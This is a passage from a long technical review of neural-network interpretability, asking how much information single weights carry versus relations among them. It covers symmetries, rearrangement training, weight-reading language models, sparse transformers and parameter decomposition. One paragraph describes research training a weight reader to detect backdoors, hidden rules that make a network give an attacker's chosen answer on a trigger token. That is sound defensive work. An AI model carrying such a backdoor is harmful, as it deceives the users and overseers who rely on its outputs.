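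- A layer's outputs all lie in a flat subspace, so the next layer's weights are only partly determined.

They then estimated the functional dimension of 5,000 randomly initialized networks for each of several architectures. Among networks of depth 4 with the same width throughout, 25% had the maximum functional dimension at width 5, and 66% at width 15. At depth 6, the figures were 1% and 5%. The method can underestimate the functional dimension, so the true shares may be higher. The networks were also tiny, and because they were untrained, the results don't show how training affects functional dimension.

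Removing useless neurons doesn't always get rid of the hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar constructed an open set of networks that no smaller version of the same architecture could replace, but whose weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) leaves open whether almost every non-degenerate deep network is identifiable. For the architectures in Grillo and Montúfar's construction, this can be true only if those networks count as degenerate.

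All these results compare networks that share an architecture. Without that restriction, even path products can change. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Both sides equal x between 0 and 1 and are constant on either side of that range. But the left side has two hidden layers and one path from x, with product 1, while the right side has one hidden layer and two paths, with products 1 and −1.

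Zhang and Bölcskei found a complete set of rules for such equivalences by translating networks into a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. In this logic, "not x" is 1 − x, "x or y" is min(1, x + y), and "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1). The second hidden neuron of the exclusive-or network computes this last expression. On inputs between 0 and 1, the whole network computes "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)", the standard definition of exclusive-or. For non-degenerate networks with whole-number weights and with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, they proved that two networks compute the same function exactly when the axioms of this logic turn one network's formula into the other's. Additional axioms extend the result to real weights. The theorem guarantees that a finite derivation exists but doesn't bound its length.

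### How much the symmetries remove

Symmetries make many weights arbitrary, but they account for only a small part of what the weights contain. In a standard transformer with L layers, each layer has about 12d² weights: 4d² in the attention matrices and 8d² in a feedforward layer with 4d hidden neurons. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, or about d²/2. The rotation of the residual stream therefore removes about one degree of freedom in 24L. For a model with 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 numbers and attention heads of width 128, the counts are as follows, assuming ReLU neurons and no restrictions from position encoding:

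| Symmetry | Directions removed | Share of 6.4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the residual stream | 8.4 million | 0.13% |
| Changing the basis inside attention heads | 33.6 million | 0.52% |
| Rescaling hidden neurons | 0.5 million | 0.01% |

Permuting hidden neurons moves the weights between separate points, so it removes no directions, but we can count the possible orders in bits. Specifying the order of the 16,384 hidden neurons in one feedforward layer takes about 206,000 bits. The layer's 134 million weights would hold over a thousand times as much at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

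These known symmetries remove less than 1% of the degrees of freedom. Similarly, the coordinates of every town on a map depend on where the mapmaker puts the origin and which direction counts as north, so no coordinate means anything until the mapmaker chooses both. But those choices amount to only three numbers, and after that each coordinate gives information about where a town is. So the fact that all the coordinates are arbitrary doesn't imply that most of the information is relational.

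Some coordinates are less arbitrary than others. Shalizi suspects that networks have something like a full rotation symmetry, and takes this as a reason not to interpret single neurons, since an equivalent network might have no neuron that represents the same feature. But most rotations of ReLU neurons change the function, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. On the input (1, 1), the weighted sums of the two hidden neurons in the exclusive-or network are (2, 1). A quarter turn changes them to (−1, 2), ReLU changes this to (0, 2), and turning back gives (2, 0) instead of (2, 1), so the output is 2 instead of 0. Shalizi's worry applies better to the residual stream, where no ReLU acts on single coordinates.

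Even there, training can favour some coordinates over others. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. If the gradient is (3, 4), the step points along (1, 1). After the rotation used earlier, the gradient is (5, 0) and the step points along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore learn different things from the same example.

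Ordinary gradient descent preserves the equivalence between rotated networks but not between rescaled ones. In the exclusive-or network with h1's incoming weights multiplied by 10, the gradient for h1's outgoing weight is ten times as large, and each change to that weight has ten times the effect on the output. With the same learning rate, a training step therefore changes the output through that weight 100 times as much. Networks that compute the same function now can therefore compute different functions after more training.

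The remaining arbitrariness often disappears if everyone agrees on a canonical form, a rule that picks one member from each set of equivalent weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the rule might rescale each neuron so that its incoming weights, excluding the bias, have length 1, and then order the neurons by outgoing weight, largest first. Every version of the exclusive-or network then has incoming weights of 0.71, hidden biases of 0 and −0.71, and outgoing weights of 1.41 and −2.83. For attention heads, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the two matrix products as the canonical form.

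A canonical form has a surprising consequence for the information in single weights. If a collection of networks is identifiable, the function determines every canonical weight a, so nothing about a remains uncertain once the function f is known. With weights rounded to finitely many values, the mutual information is

I(f; a) = H(a) − H(a | f) = H(a)

If each function in the collection is computed by only one setting of the weights, every weight that varies across the collection carries information about the function by itself, so the strong version of the relational claim is false. The information that the weights carry individually also adds up to at least the total, because the sum of their entropies is at least their joint entropy, which here equals the entropy of the function. A measure of relational information that subtracts this sum from the total would therefore be zero or negative.

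This result concerns the complete function, but people usually want to know something narrower, such as whether a network gives a certain kind of answer. In the earlier network b × ReLU(ax), each weight is +1 or −1 at random and carries 1 bit about the function. Whether the output rises or falls with x, where it isn't zero, depends only on whether a and b have the same sign. Either weight alone therefore carries 0 bits about whether the output rises or falls, and the two together carry 1 bit.

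## Experiments on single weights and on how weights are arranged

Reordering hidden neurons leaves a network's function unchanged because every neuron takes its weights with it, but moving individual weights can change the function. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained a network of about 127,000 weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 82.36% of the test images correctly. Ahmed then shuffled the values within each of the network's 22 arrays of numbers. This kept the same values in every array but reduced accuracy to 7.78%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

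So the positions of the weights matter, but this doesn't show that the information lies in the relationships between them. Shuffling the numbers in a phone book among the names would also ruin the book, even though each original entry was informative by itself.

### Training by rearrangement

Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, trained networks only by rearranging their weights. The idea came from examining VGG16, an image classifier. In one layer of 4,096 neurons, they sorted each neuron's incoming weights from smallest to largest. The sorted lists were almost identical, so the neurons responded to different things because their weights were in different orders.

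Their training method starts from random weights and stores a sorted copy of each neuron's incoming weights. The optimizer Adam then trains the network normally for a set number of steps. After that, the method replaces each neuron's weights with its original ones, arranged to match the ranking of Adam's values. Suppose a neuron started with the weights (0.3, −0.5, 0.1) and Adam changes them to (−0.2, 0.9, 0.4). The second weight is now the largest and the first the smallest, so the neuron gets (−0.5, 0.3, 0.1). The cycle repeats until training ends, and the finished network contains exactly the random numbers it started with.

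On the MNIST handwritten digits, a network trained this way misclassified about 0.24% of the test images, slightly fewer than the same network trained with Adam. On CIFAR-10, Adam usually did slightly better. The method also worked when Qiu and Suda set many of the initial weights to zero at random. The zeros could then change places with other weights, so training could rewire the network. Accuracy held up with 70% of the weights at zero and dropped sharply at 90%.

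In the most extreme version, all the nonzero weights had the same value. A network with no hidden layer, in which 40% of the weights were zero and the rest were 0.08, classified about 85.5% of the MNIST digits correctly. Each of its ten outputs adds up the brightness of the pixels connected to it and multiplies the total by 0.08. A network with two hidden layers and 90% of its weights set to zero classified about 53% correctly, or 78% with a better choice of which weights to set to zero.

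A network keeps much of its freedom when its weight values are fixed and only their arrangement can change. Qiu and Suda calculate that one of their CIFAR-10 networks, with 4.3 million weights, has about 10^16,000,000 possible arrangements. Specifying one of them takes about 53 million bits, or 12 bits per weight, whereas trained transformers held only about 2 to 4 bits per parameter in the storage experiments described earlier.

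Qiu and Suda conclude that most of what training encodes is in the locations of the weights. But location and value are hard to separate here, because if every neuron has nearly the same sorted list of weights, someone who knows that list can infer a weight's rank from its value and vice versa. For example, whether a pixel has one of a neuron's strongest connections depends on how its weight compares with the neuron's other weights, but someone who knows the common list can tell from that weight alone. The experiments show that a network can classify images well without finely tuned values, but they don't show how much can be learned from a single weight at a known position.

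The evidence also comes only from image classifiers trained on small datasets, and the method still needs Adam to adjust the weights' values between rearrangements. When Adam ran for 2,000 steps at a time, accuracy changed abruptly at each rearrangement. Qiu and Suda took this as a sign that Adam had stored something the ranking didn't capture, though losing it did little harm to final accuracy.

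### Masks over random weights

Related experiments leave a network's random weights in place and only choose which ones to delete. Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that deleting the right weights from an untrained network could raise its accuracy to 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave each connection a score, trained the scores by gradient descent and kept the highest-scoring connections. In a large random network, they found a subnetwork that matched a smaller, conventionally trained network on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs.

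N weights have 2^N possible masks, so a mask holds at most one bit per weight. Qiu and Suda compared masking weights with rearranging them on two CIFAR-10 networks, with half the weights at zero. Masking reached about 78% and 86% accuracy, and rearrangement about 78% and 88.5%. In the second network, specifying an arrangement takes up to about 27 million bits and specifying a mask at most 2.4 million, so the extra freedom added only about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Masking worked better when all the random weights had the same size and differed only in sign.

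Masked networks resemble the cipher discussed earlier, in which a file of coin tosses and an altered message are informative only together. The random weights existed before anyone chose a task, so by themselves they hold no information about it. The mask is fitted to those particular weights, and there is no reason to expect it to work on a different random draw. The resemblance does not extend to Qiu and Suda's single-value networks, where weights differ only in whether they are zero, so the pattern of zeros holds everything the network has learned.

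### Accuracy from weight statistics

One can learn a surprising amount about a network after discarding the arrangement of its weights. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights, on four datasets. They varied the optimizer, the learning rate and other settings, so some networks learned well and others barely learned. They then trained a second program to predict a network's test accuracy from its weights, without running the network.

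Unterthiner and colleagues got their best predictions from 56 statistics: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and quartiles of the weights in each of the four layers, and the same for the biases. These predictions had an R² between 0.984 and 0.993, depending on the dataset, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Predictions from the full list of weights scored slightly lower, probably because the predictor had to find the useful patterns among thousands of numbers.

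None of the 56 statistics depends on where in its layer a weight is, so scrambling the weights within a layer, or the biases within a layer, doesn't change the prediction. In Ahmed's experiment, the original and scrambled CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies 75 points apart. Any predictor that uses only statistics that ignore position must give both networks the same score, so it must be wrong by at least 37 points about one of them.

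The method works because it is applied only to networks produced by ordinary training, where the statistics reflect how training went. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, one group performed near chance and another did well. A single number, the largest bias in the final layer, separated the two groups perfectly. It was below 0.1 in every poor network and above 0.1 in every good one. All biases started at zero, so a small one suggests that training had barely changed it.

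A network's accuracy is very weak evidence of which function it computes. Two networks that each classify half the test images correctly may succeed on different halves. The predictors also worked across datasets. For example, one trained on digit classifiers could rank photograph classifiers by accuracy fairly well. Transfers between datasets scored between 0.60 and 0.80 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 an unrelated one. Nobody can work out what a classifier has learned to recognize from signs of successful training that digit and photograph classifiers share.

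### Language models that read weights

Predicting a network's properties from its weights has since become its own research area, which Han, Wang and colleagues reviewed in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026). Some of the newest work uses language models to turn a network's weights into a description of what it does, which is much closer to knowing the network's function.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights to work out the outputs of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights each. When the model had to compute a whole feedforward block in one step, its accuracy stopped rising at 45%, the same as a classifier that ignores the block's weights. They then had the model multiply a vector by one weight matrix at a time, while ordinary code applied the nonlinear functions and passed each result to the next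 step. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. The model could learn to use each matrix, but it had not learned to combine them, and the function the weights compute depends on how they are combined.

Kabra and colleagues also trained a reader to detect backdoors, hidden rules that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer when a certain token appears. Given a random pair of networks, one clean and one backdoored, the reader ranked the backdoored one as more suspicious 93% of the time for the easiest type of backdoor and 81% of the time across four types. The 81% fell to 73% when training started from the model that had learned to simulate transformers. Kabra and colleagues explain that the detection questions are about weight statistics, and that knowing how to simulate a network helps little with those.

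General-purpose language models can now do some of this without special training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools. Astra correctly named the game, Breakout, with 99% confidence. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test with networks for four games. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, but shuffling the weights within each matrix reduced both models' accuracy to chance.

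The models needed the positions of the weights, but perhaps not much else. The networks receive the game as a 10 × 10 grid with five channels, and the prompt describes what each channel represents, such as the player or the obstacles. Each of the 500 inputs feeds 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in the first layer. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used a few lines of code to colour each grid cell by the size of its weights. The picture shows Breakout's paddle as a line along the bottom and Pac-Man's maze as a maze. Goworek and colleagues explain that if nothing ever appears in a cell during training, its weights receive no updates and stay small.

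Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could identify more than a game's layout by training networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player shoots by pressing "up" or "down", and Astra worked this out in only one of three attempts. The positions of objects can be read from the weights attached to each input, but the effect of an action depends on how those weights connect to the rest of the network. Astra mostly failed to identify these effects.

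Ahmed found a similar gap when testing Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers, although most of the tests were single runs. The model identified two groups in the CIFAR-10 network's output weights, which correspond to vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, it still found the two groups, but it named the classes according to the standard order and misidentified every pair it interpreted. It also described a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs.

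A network is far easier to read when a language model wrote its weights. Astra wrote a Breakout network in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate it into ordinary code without running it, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports similar sparsity in 21 transformers whose weights were written rather than trained. In these, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small integers or powers of two. These networks are legible partly because someone designed them as programs, so they don't show whether a trained network with as many zeros would also be legible.

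### Transformers with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict text with few connections by repeatedly setting all but the largest weights to zero during training. A neuron in an ordinary dense transformer may add up thousands of inputs and take part in many unrelated computations, whereas a neuron in a sparse one may have fewer than ten inputs, few enough for a person to look at them all.

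The aim was to find circuits, small sets of weights that together perform a particular task. One circuit determines whether a string in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and it contains one neuron that responds to double quotes and another to single quotes. However, a sparse transformer predicts text less well than a dense one of similar size.

In the post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) questioned how much such circuits reveal. Researchers find a circuit by deleting the parts of the network that a task doesn't seem to need. The remaining parts may do the task differently from the complete network, so the circuit could be easy to understand without explaining how the complete network does the task.

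### A rule for each weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task in advance. They took one weight at a time and asked on which inputs it matters, leaving the rest of the network in place. They studied the Python transformer of Gao and colleagues, in which about 99% of the weights are zero, and a transformer that Drori had trained on simple stories, in which about 98% are. For comparison they used a dense version of Drori's model and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. They sampled nonzero weights from the feedforward layers and put each through the same procedure:

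1. Set the weight to zero and run the network on a large body of text. Record how much its prediction changes at each token.
2. Show a language model the places where the prediction changed most, and have it write 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short piece of code that returns true or false for each token.
3. Test each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule is true, and then by removing it only where the rule is true.
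4. Keep the best rule and test it on new text.

The scoring uses the network's average loss in predicting the next token. Let L be the loss of the intact network and L + Δ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. If restoring the weight only where the rule is true brings the loss down to L_rule, then

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) / Δ

A recovery of 1 means the weight's whole effect occurs where the rule is true. The "inverse" is the same quantity with the weight restored only where the rule is false, and it should be close to 0. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a rule needs at least 0.75 to pass. A rule that is always true would get a perfect score, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rejected any rule that was true for more than half the tokens. A random rule that is true for a share p of the tokens scores about p, so this limit keeps its score to about 0.5 at most.

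For one weight in the Python transformer, the best rule was that the token is "import" or "from", with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. Removing the weight raised the loss by only 0.00042, from about 2.34, but the whole increase came from those two tokens.

Because the language model might have found a rule that fits one sample of text by luck, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim divided the text into 12 slices. They used one to write and choose the rules, another for a first check, and the other ten to compute an average score. A weight counted as robustly interpretable only if its average score passed the threshold and was clearly distinguishable from the scores of uninterpretable weights.

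| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new slice | Robust over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a different range, 12 to 31%, for the share of a sparse transformer's weights that have a short description of their function. This range doesn't match any column of the table, and the paper doesn't derive it. The closest figure in the text is 20 to 30%, which applies only to sparse-model weights whose removal strongly affects the loss. For nonzero weights in general, the appropriate figures are the robust rates of 15.0% and 9.6%.

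Replacing the language model that wrote the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points. Stronger models found more rules that passed. The four networks ranked in the same order each time, so the gap between sparse and dense networks is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

The percentages also have different denominators. If the feedforward layers of Drori's sparse model are as sparse as the model overall, 2% of their weights are nonzero and 9.6% of those are robustly interpretable, or about 0.2% of all weights, zeros included. In the dense version, where nearly all weights are nonzero, the figure is 1.5%. The dense model may therefore contain several times as many interpretable weights as the sparse one, along with far more uninterpretable ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of weights in the sparse models can be explained, but nearly all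 of these are zeros, which have no effect to explain.

The case studies show what single weights can add to a description of a neuron. One neuron in the Python transformer responds mainly to numbers, so someone looking only at its activations would call it a digit detector. The procedure found a separate rule for each of its nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for numbers with two or three digits. A neuron in the story model responds to verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its weights increase its activation on those verbs, while others reduce it on "thought" and "believed". But 66 of its 86 nonzero input weights had effects too small to measure.

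The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They are also limited to short tests on nearby tokens. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the rule could look back up to eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Other weights may fail because what they do depends on something a short rule can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and in that respect the rates are underestimates.

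### What removing a weight measures

Dense networks occasionally contain a single weight with an enormous effect. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one in Llama-7B, a model with almost 7 billion weights. When they removed it, the model produced nonsense and did no better than guessing on multiple-choice tests. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, made little difference. The super weight produces a very large activation in an early layer that later layers depend on.

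Putting that one weight back restores the model completely, so everything else the model needs must have been in the other weights. The model's knowledge of language is therefore not in that weight. Similarly, deleting one character can stop a computer program from running, even though the rest of the program is still there.

The same objection applies to ablation generally, including the single-weight study. Ablation measures what a weight does given all the other weights, so its results are about relationships between weights. For example, in the exclusive-or network from the first section, y = h1 − 2h2, removing the weight of −2 changes the output only for the input (1, 1), from 0 to 2. The rule "both inputs are 1" therefore has a recovery of 1, an inverse of 0 and a perfect score. But the same weight would have no effect on any of the four inputs if the bias of h2 were −2, so the rule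 holds only for this network.

A weight can have a large ablation effect without being informative by itself. In the earlier network that computes abx, setting a to zero makes the output zero for every input, yet knowing only the value of a gives 0 bits of information about the function.

The objection is correct, but it affects some versions of the relational claim more than others. The ablation results are hardly evidence for or against the strong version, because they don't measure what can be learned from a weight's value alone. Someone studying a particular network has all its other weights too, so the results are relevant to the methodological version, which recommends working with units larger than a weight. If a short rule predicts where a weight matters in text the rule's author never saw, then the weight is a usable unit of explanation in that network. This is true of a minority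 of the nonzero weights in the sparse models and almost none in the dense ones.

Ablating a weight also has an advantage over looking at its size, because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the size of its incoming weights but not the effect of setting one of them to zero. Rotating a transformer's residual stream does change the effect of zeroing a weight, since each new weight is a mixture of old ones. A rotation would also turn most of a sparse network's zeros into nonzero numbers, so training for sparsity favours particular coordinates. This may be partly why single weights are easier to interpret in sparse networks.

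Testing one weight at a time can't show how the effects combine. In the exclusive-or network, removing the output weight of h2 gives a total squared error of 4 over the four inputs, and removing that of h1 gives 6. Adding the two separate errors would predict 10 for removing both, but the actual error is 2, because the output is then always zero, which is correct for two of the four inputs. Checking every pair would reveal such cases, but a network with 20,000 nonzero weights has about 200 million pairs.

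## Groups of weights as the units of explanation

The methodological version of the relational claim recommends working with units larger than a weight, so it depends on finding the right units. Researchers can't try every candidate, because a network with N weights has 2^N groups of weights, and a unit could also include only part of a weight's value, as the rose and steak memories did in the connectionist example. Some useful units follow from the network's architecture, but researchers have to search for others.

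### Products of matrices

The easiest groups to justify are matrices that affect the output only through their product, as an attention head's query and key matrices do. If r and s are the residual-stream vectors of two tokens, written as rows, the head computes how strongly the first attends to the second as

score = (rW_Q)(sW_K)ᵀ = r(W_Q W_Kᵀ)sᵀ

and then turns the scores into proportions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore treated the product W_Q W_Kᵀ as one object.

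Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and a verb has the vector (1, 0) and a noun (0, 1). Each matrix then has one row for verbs and one for nouns:

| | W_Q | W_K | W_Q W_Kᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Noun | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the product, a verb gives a noun a score of 1, and every other combination scores 0. This is hard to see in the separate matrices. The noun's query, which is its row of W_Q, is (1, 1). It has no effect because it is at right angles to the only nonzero key, the noun's (1, −1). Someone looking at W_Q alone could wrongly conclude that nouns attend to something, because the noun row is nonzero. If the noun's query were (1, 0), nouns would attend to other nouns.

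The value and output matrices work the same way. Their product, W_V W_O, determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends to a token.

Layers also combine through products of their weights, because each layer reads what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Suppose one neuron writes (2, −1) to the stream and a later neuron reads it with weights (1, 2). The first neuron's direct effect on the second is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0, although all four weights are nonzero. If the second neuron's weights were (1, −1), the effect would be 3. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights. Rotating the residual stream can change all the individual weights involved but leaves the virtual weights unchanged.

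A virtual weight describes only the direct route between two neurons, but layers in between may take in the first neuron's output and pass on an altered version. Virtual weights can also outnumber the weights that produce them. For example, two feedforward layers of 3,072 neurons each, connected by a stream of 768 numbers, have 9.4 million virtual weights, computed from 4.7 million ordinary ones.

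### Bilinear layers

Products like these stop at a nonlinearity. Which neurons are active in a ReLU layer depends on the input, so no fixed product of weights describes the entire layer. One solution is to build networks with a nonlinearity that is easier to analyse. In a bilinear layer, each neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) writes the layer as

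g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A neuron with weights w and v therefore outputs the sum of w_i v_j x_i x_j over all pairs of inputs i and j. Each pair has its own coefficient, w_i v_j, which gives the strength of the interaction between the two inputs. The coefficients for all the neurons form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array with one entry for each neuron and pair of inputs.

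A single bilinear neuron can compute exclusive-or. With w = v = (1, −1), its output is (x1 − x2)² = x1² − 2x1x2 + x2², which is 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four binary inputs. Two neurons that compute x1(x1 − 2x2) and x2 × x2 give the same function when we add their outputs. The weights look quite different, but in both cases the coefficients form the same table, once we split the coefficient of x1x2 equally between the two orders:

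| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −1 |
| x2 | −1 | 1 |

An eigendecomposition breaks such a table into directions that contribute separately to the output. Here the direction (0.71, −0.71) has strength 2, and a second direction has strength 0. The function is therefore 2(0.71x1 − 0.71x2)², which measures how different the inputs are.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied this analysis to toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They found interpretable low-rank structure, meaning that a few directions accounted for much of the computation. Bilinear layers also performed competitively with the usual MLP layers.

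Eigenvectors are one of the few units of explanation that we can compute directly from the weights, but this works only for networks built with bilinear layers. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen at right angles to one another, and there are then no more of them than there are inputs. If the network uses more features than that, or features at other angles, the eigenvectors can't match them one for one.

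### Interference weights

Networks often do use more features than they have dimensions. This is superposition, and it makes connections between features hard to read.

Suppose a stream of two numbers has to carry three features. The best a network can do is place them 120 degrees apart, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer has one ReLU neuron for each feature, whose input weights are that feature's vector. The virtual weight from each feature is 1 to its own neuron and −0.5 to each of the other two.

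When only one feature is active, the negative connections have no effect on the output, because the neurons receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns this into 1, 0 and 0. They are interference weights, which exist only because three vectors in a plane can't all be at right angles, though someone reading the weights alone might conclude that each feature suppresses the other two. When two features are active together, the negative connections do reduce the output, since each of the two neurons receives 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

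A connection of −0.5 between two features may or may not be useful. A network might use evidence of a cat as evidence against a dog, but we can't tell from the value alone whether it does. To find out, we need to know which features occur together or what happens when we remove the connection.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues met this problem in *Circuit Insights* (2025) when they tried to describe features from weights alone. They used transcoders, wide substitutes for feedforward layers trained to imitate the original layer with only a few units active at a time. The connection from an earlier unit to a later one is the product of the earlier unit's output weight vector and the later unit's input weight vector. They assumed that a connection is meaningful only if it is much larger than the rest, and set the cutoff at three standard deviations. They then ran the candidate tokens through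 the model and kept only those that activated the feature.

This method matched or beat existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens, but features that depend on context still required data. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also report that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had tried to deal with interference by averaging each connection's contribution over a dataset. The averages often differed substantially from the raw connections, so the result depended on the dataset.

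### Sign patterns as codes

In some small networks, the pattern of overlaps between features can be read directly from the weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks to compute logical formulas such as "(x3 and x6) or (x2 and x4)", then looked only at whether each weight was positive, negative or zero.

They propose that the network gives each "and" in the formula a code, a set of neurons that all compute it. For inputs of 0 or 1, a neuron can compute "x1 and x2" as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), like the second hidden neuron of the exclusive-or network. Two codes may share a neuron. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are the code for "x1 and x2", neurons 2 and 3 are the code for "x1 and x3", and every neuron has a bias of −1:

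| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | + | + | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | + | + | + |
| Neuron 3 | + | 0 | + |

If each positive weight is 1 and only x2 and x3 are true, neuron 2 outputs 1 although neither "and" is satisfied. But neurons 1 and 3 output 0, so each code totals 1. When x1 and x2 are true and x3 is false, the first code totals 2 and the second totals 1. A threshold between 1 and 2 therefore gives the right answer despite the shared neuron.

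The formula can be recovered from the signs of the weights, though no single sign is enough to tell which inputs belong together. Inputs x1 and x2 both have positive weights to two of the same neurons, as do x1 and x3, while x2 and x3 share only one such neuron.

Adler and colleagues found these patterns far more often than expected by chance, and decoded several complete networks without running them. However, the networks were small, most had a single hidden layer, and all the main tasks were logical formulas, for which this kind of code was already known to work in theory. Rescaling a ReLU neuron preserves the signs of its weights, but rotating a transformer's residual stream can change them, so the method would need another way to choose coordinates in the residual stream.

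### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an existing network into parts and judges the parts by how removing them changes the output. An interference weight that doesn't affect the output then doesn't need an explanation.

The network that linked the sight of a rose and a steak to their smells is an example of what such a method should find. The weights for the rose form a rank-one matrix, in which every entry is the product of a number from one list and a number from another. This matrix responds to one direction in the input, the sight of the rose, and produces output in another, the smell. The weights for the steak form a second rank-one matrix, which is not needed when the input is the sight of a rose.

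But there are other ways to split the sum of these two matrices. One matrix could turn the sum of the two visual patterns into the sum of the smells, and the other could turn the difference between the visual patterns into the difference between the smells. With suitable scaling, these add up to the same weights. The sight of a rose would then need both matrices, whereas the original split needs only one. So the weights alone don't determine the parts, and we must also consider which inputs the network receives.

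A parameter component is a vector in the space of all weights, and a good set of components should have four properties:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- On any input, the network needs as few of them as possible.
- We can remove any or all of the others, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each component is simple.

The third property rules out components that produce the right outputs but have nothing to do with how the network works. Without it, someone could invent a separate component for every training example that produces the right output for that example, and add one more component to make the total come out right. This decomposition would fail if the unneeded components were left partly switched on, because they would disturb the output.

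*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, in which each component is a full set of weights for the network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes, then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components. Training adjusts the components until this reduced network reproduces the original output, and penalizes components whose matrices have a high rank.

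In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) identified three problems with this method. Every component takes as much memory as the network itself. The right value of k is usually unknown, and the method worked only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

Their replacement splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size needs only 1,536 numbers. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Small auxiliary networks predict how important each subcomponent is on a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

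mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training requires the output to stay the same and penalizes high values of g, so a subcomponent should get a high value only if the network needs it. This method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models that Bushnaq and colleagues tried, including two that had defeated the earlier method.

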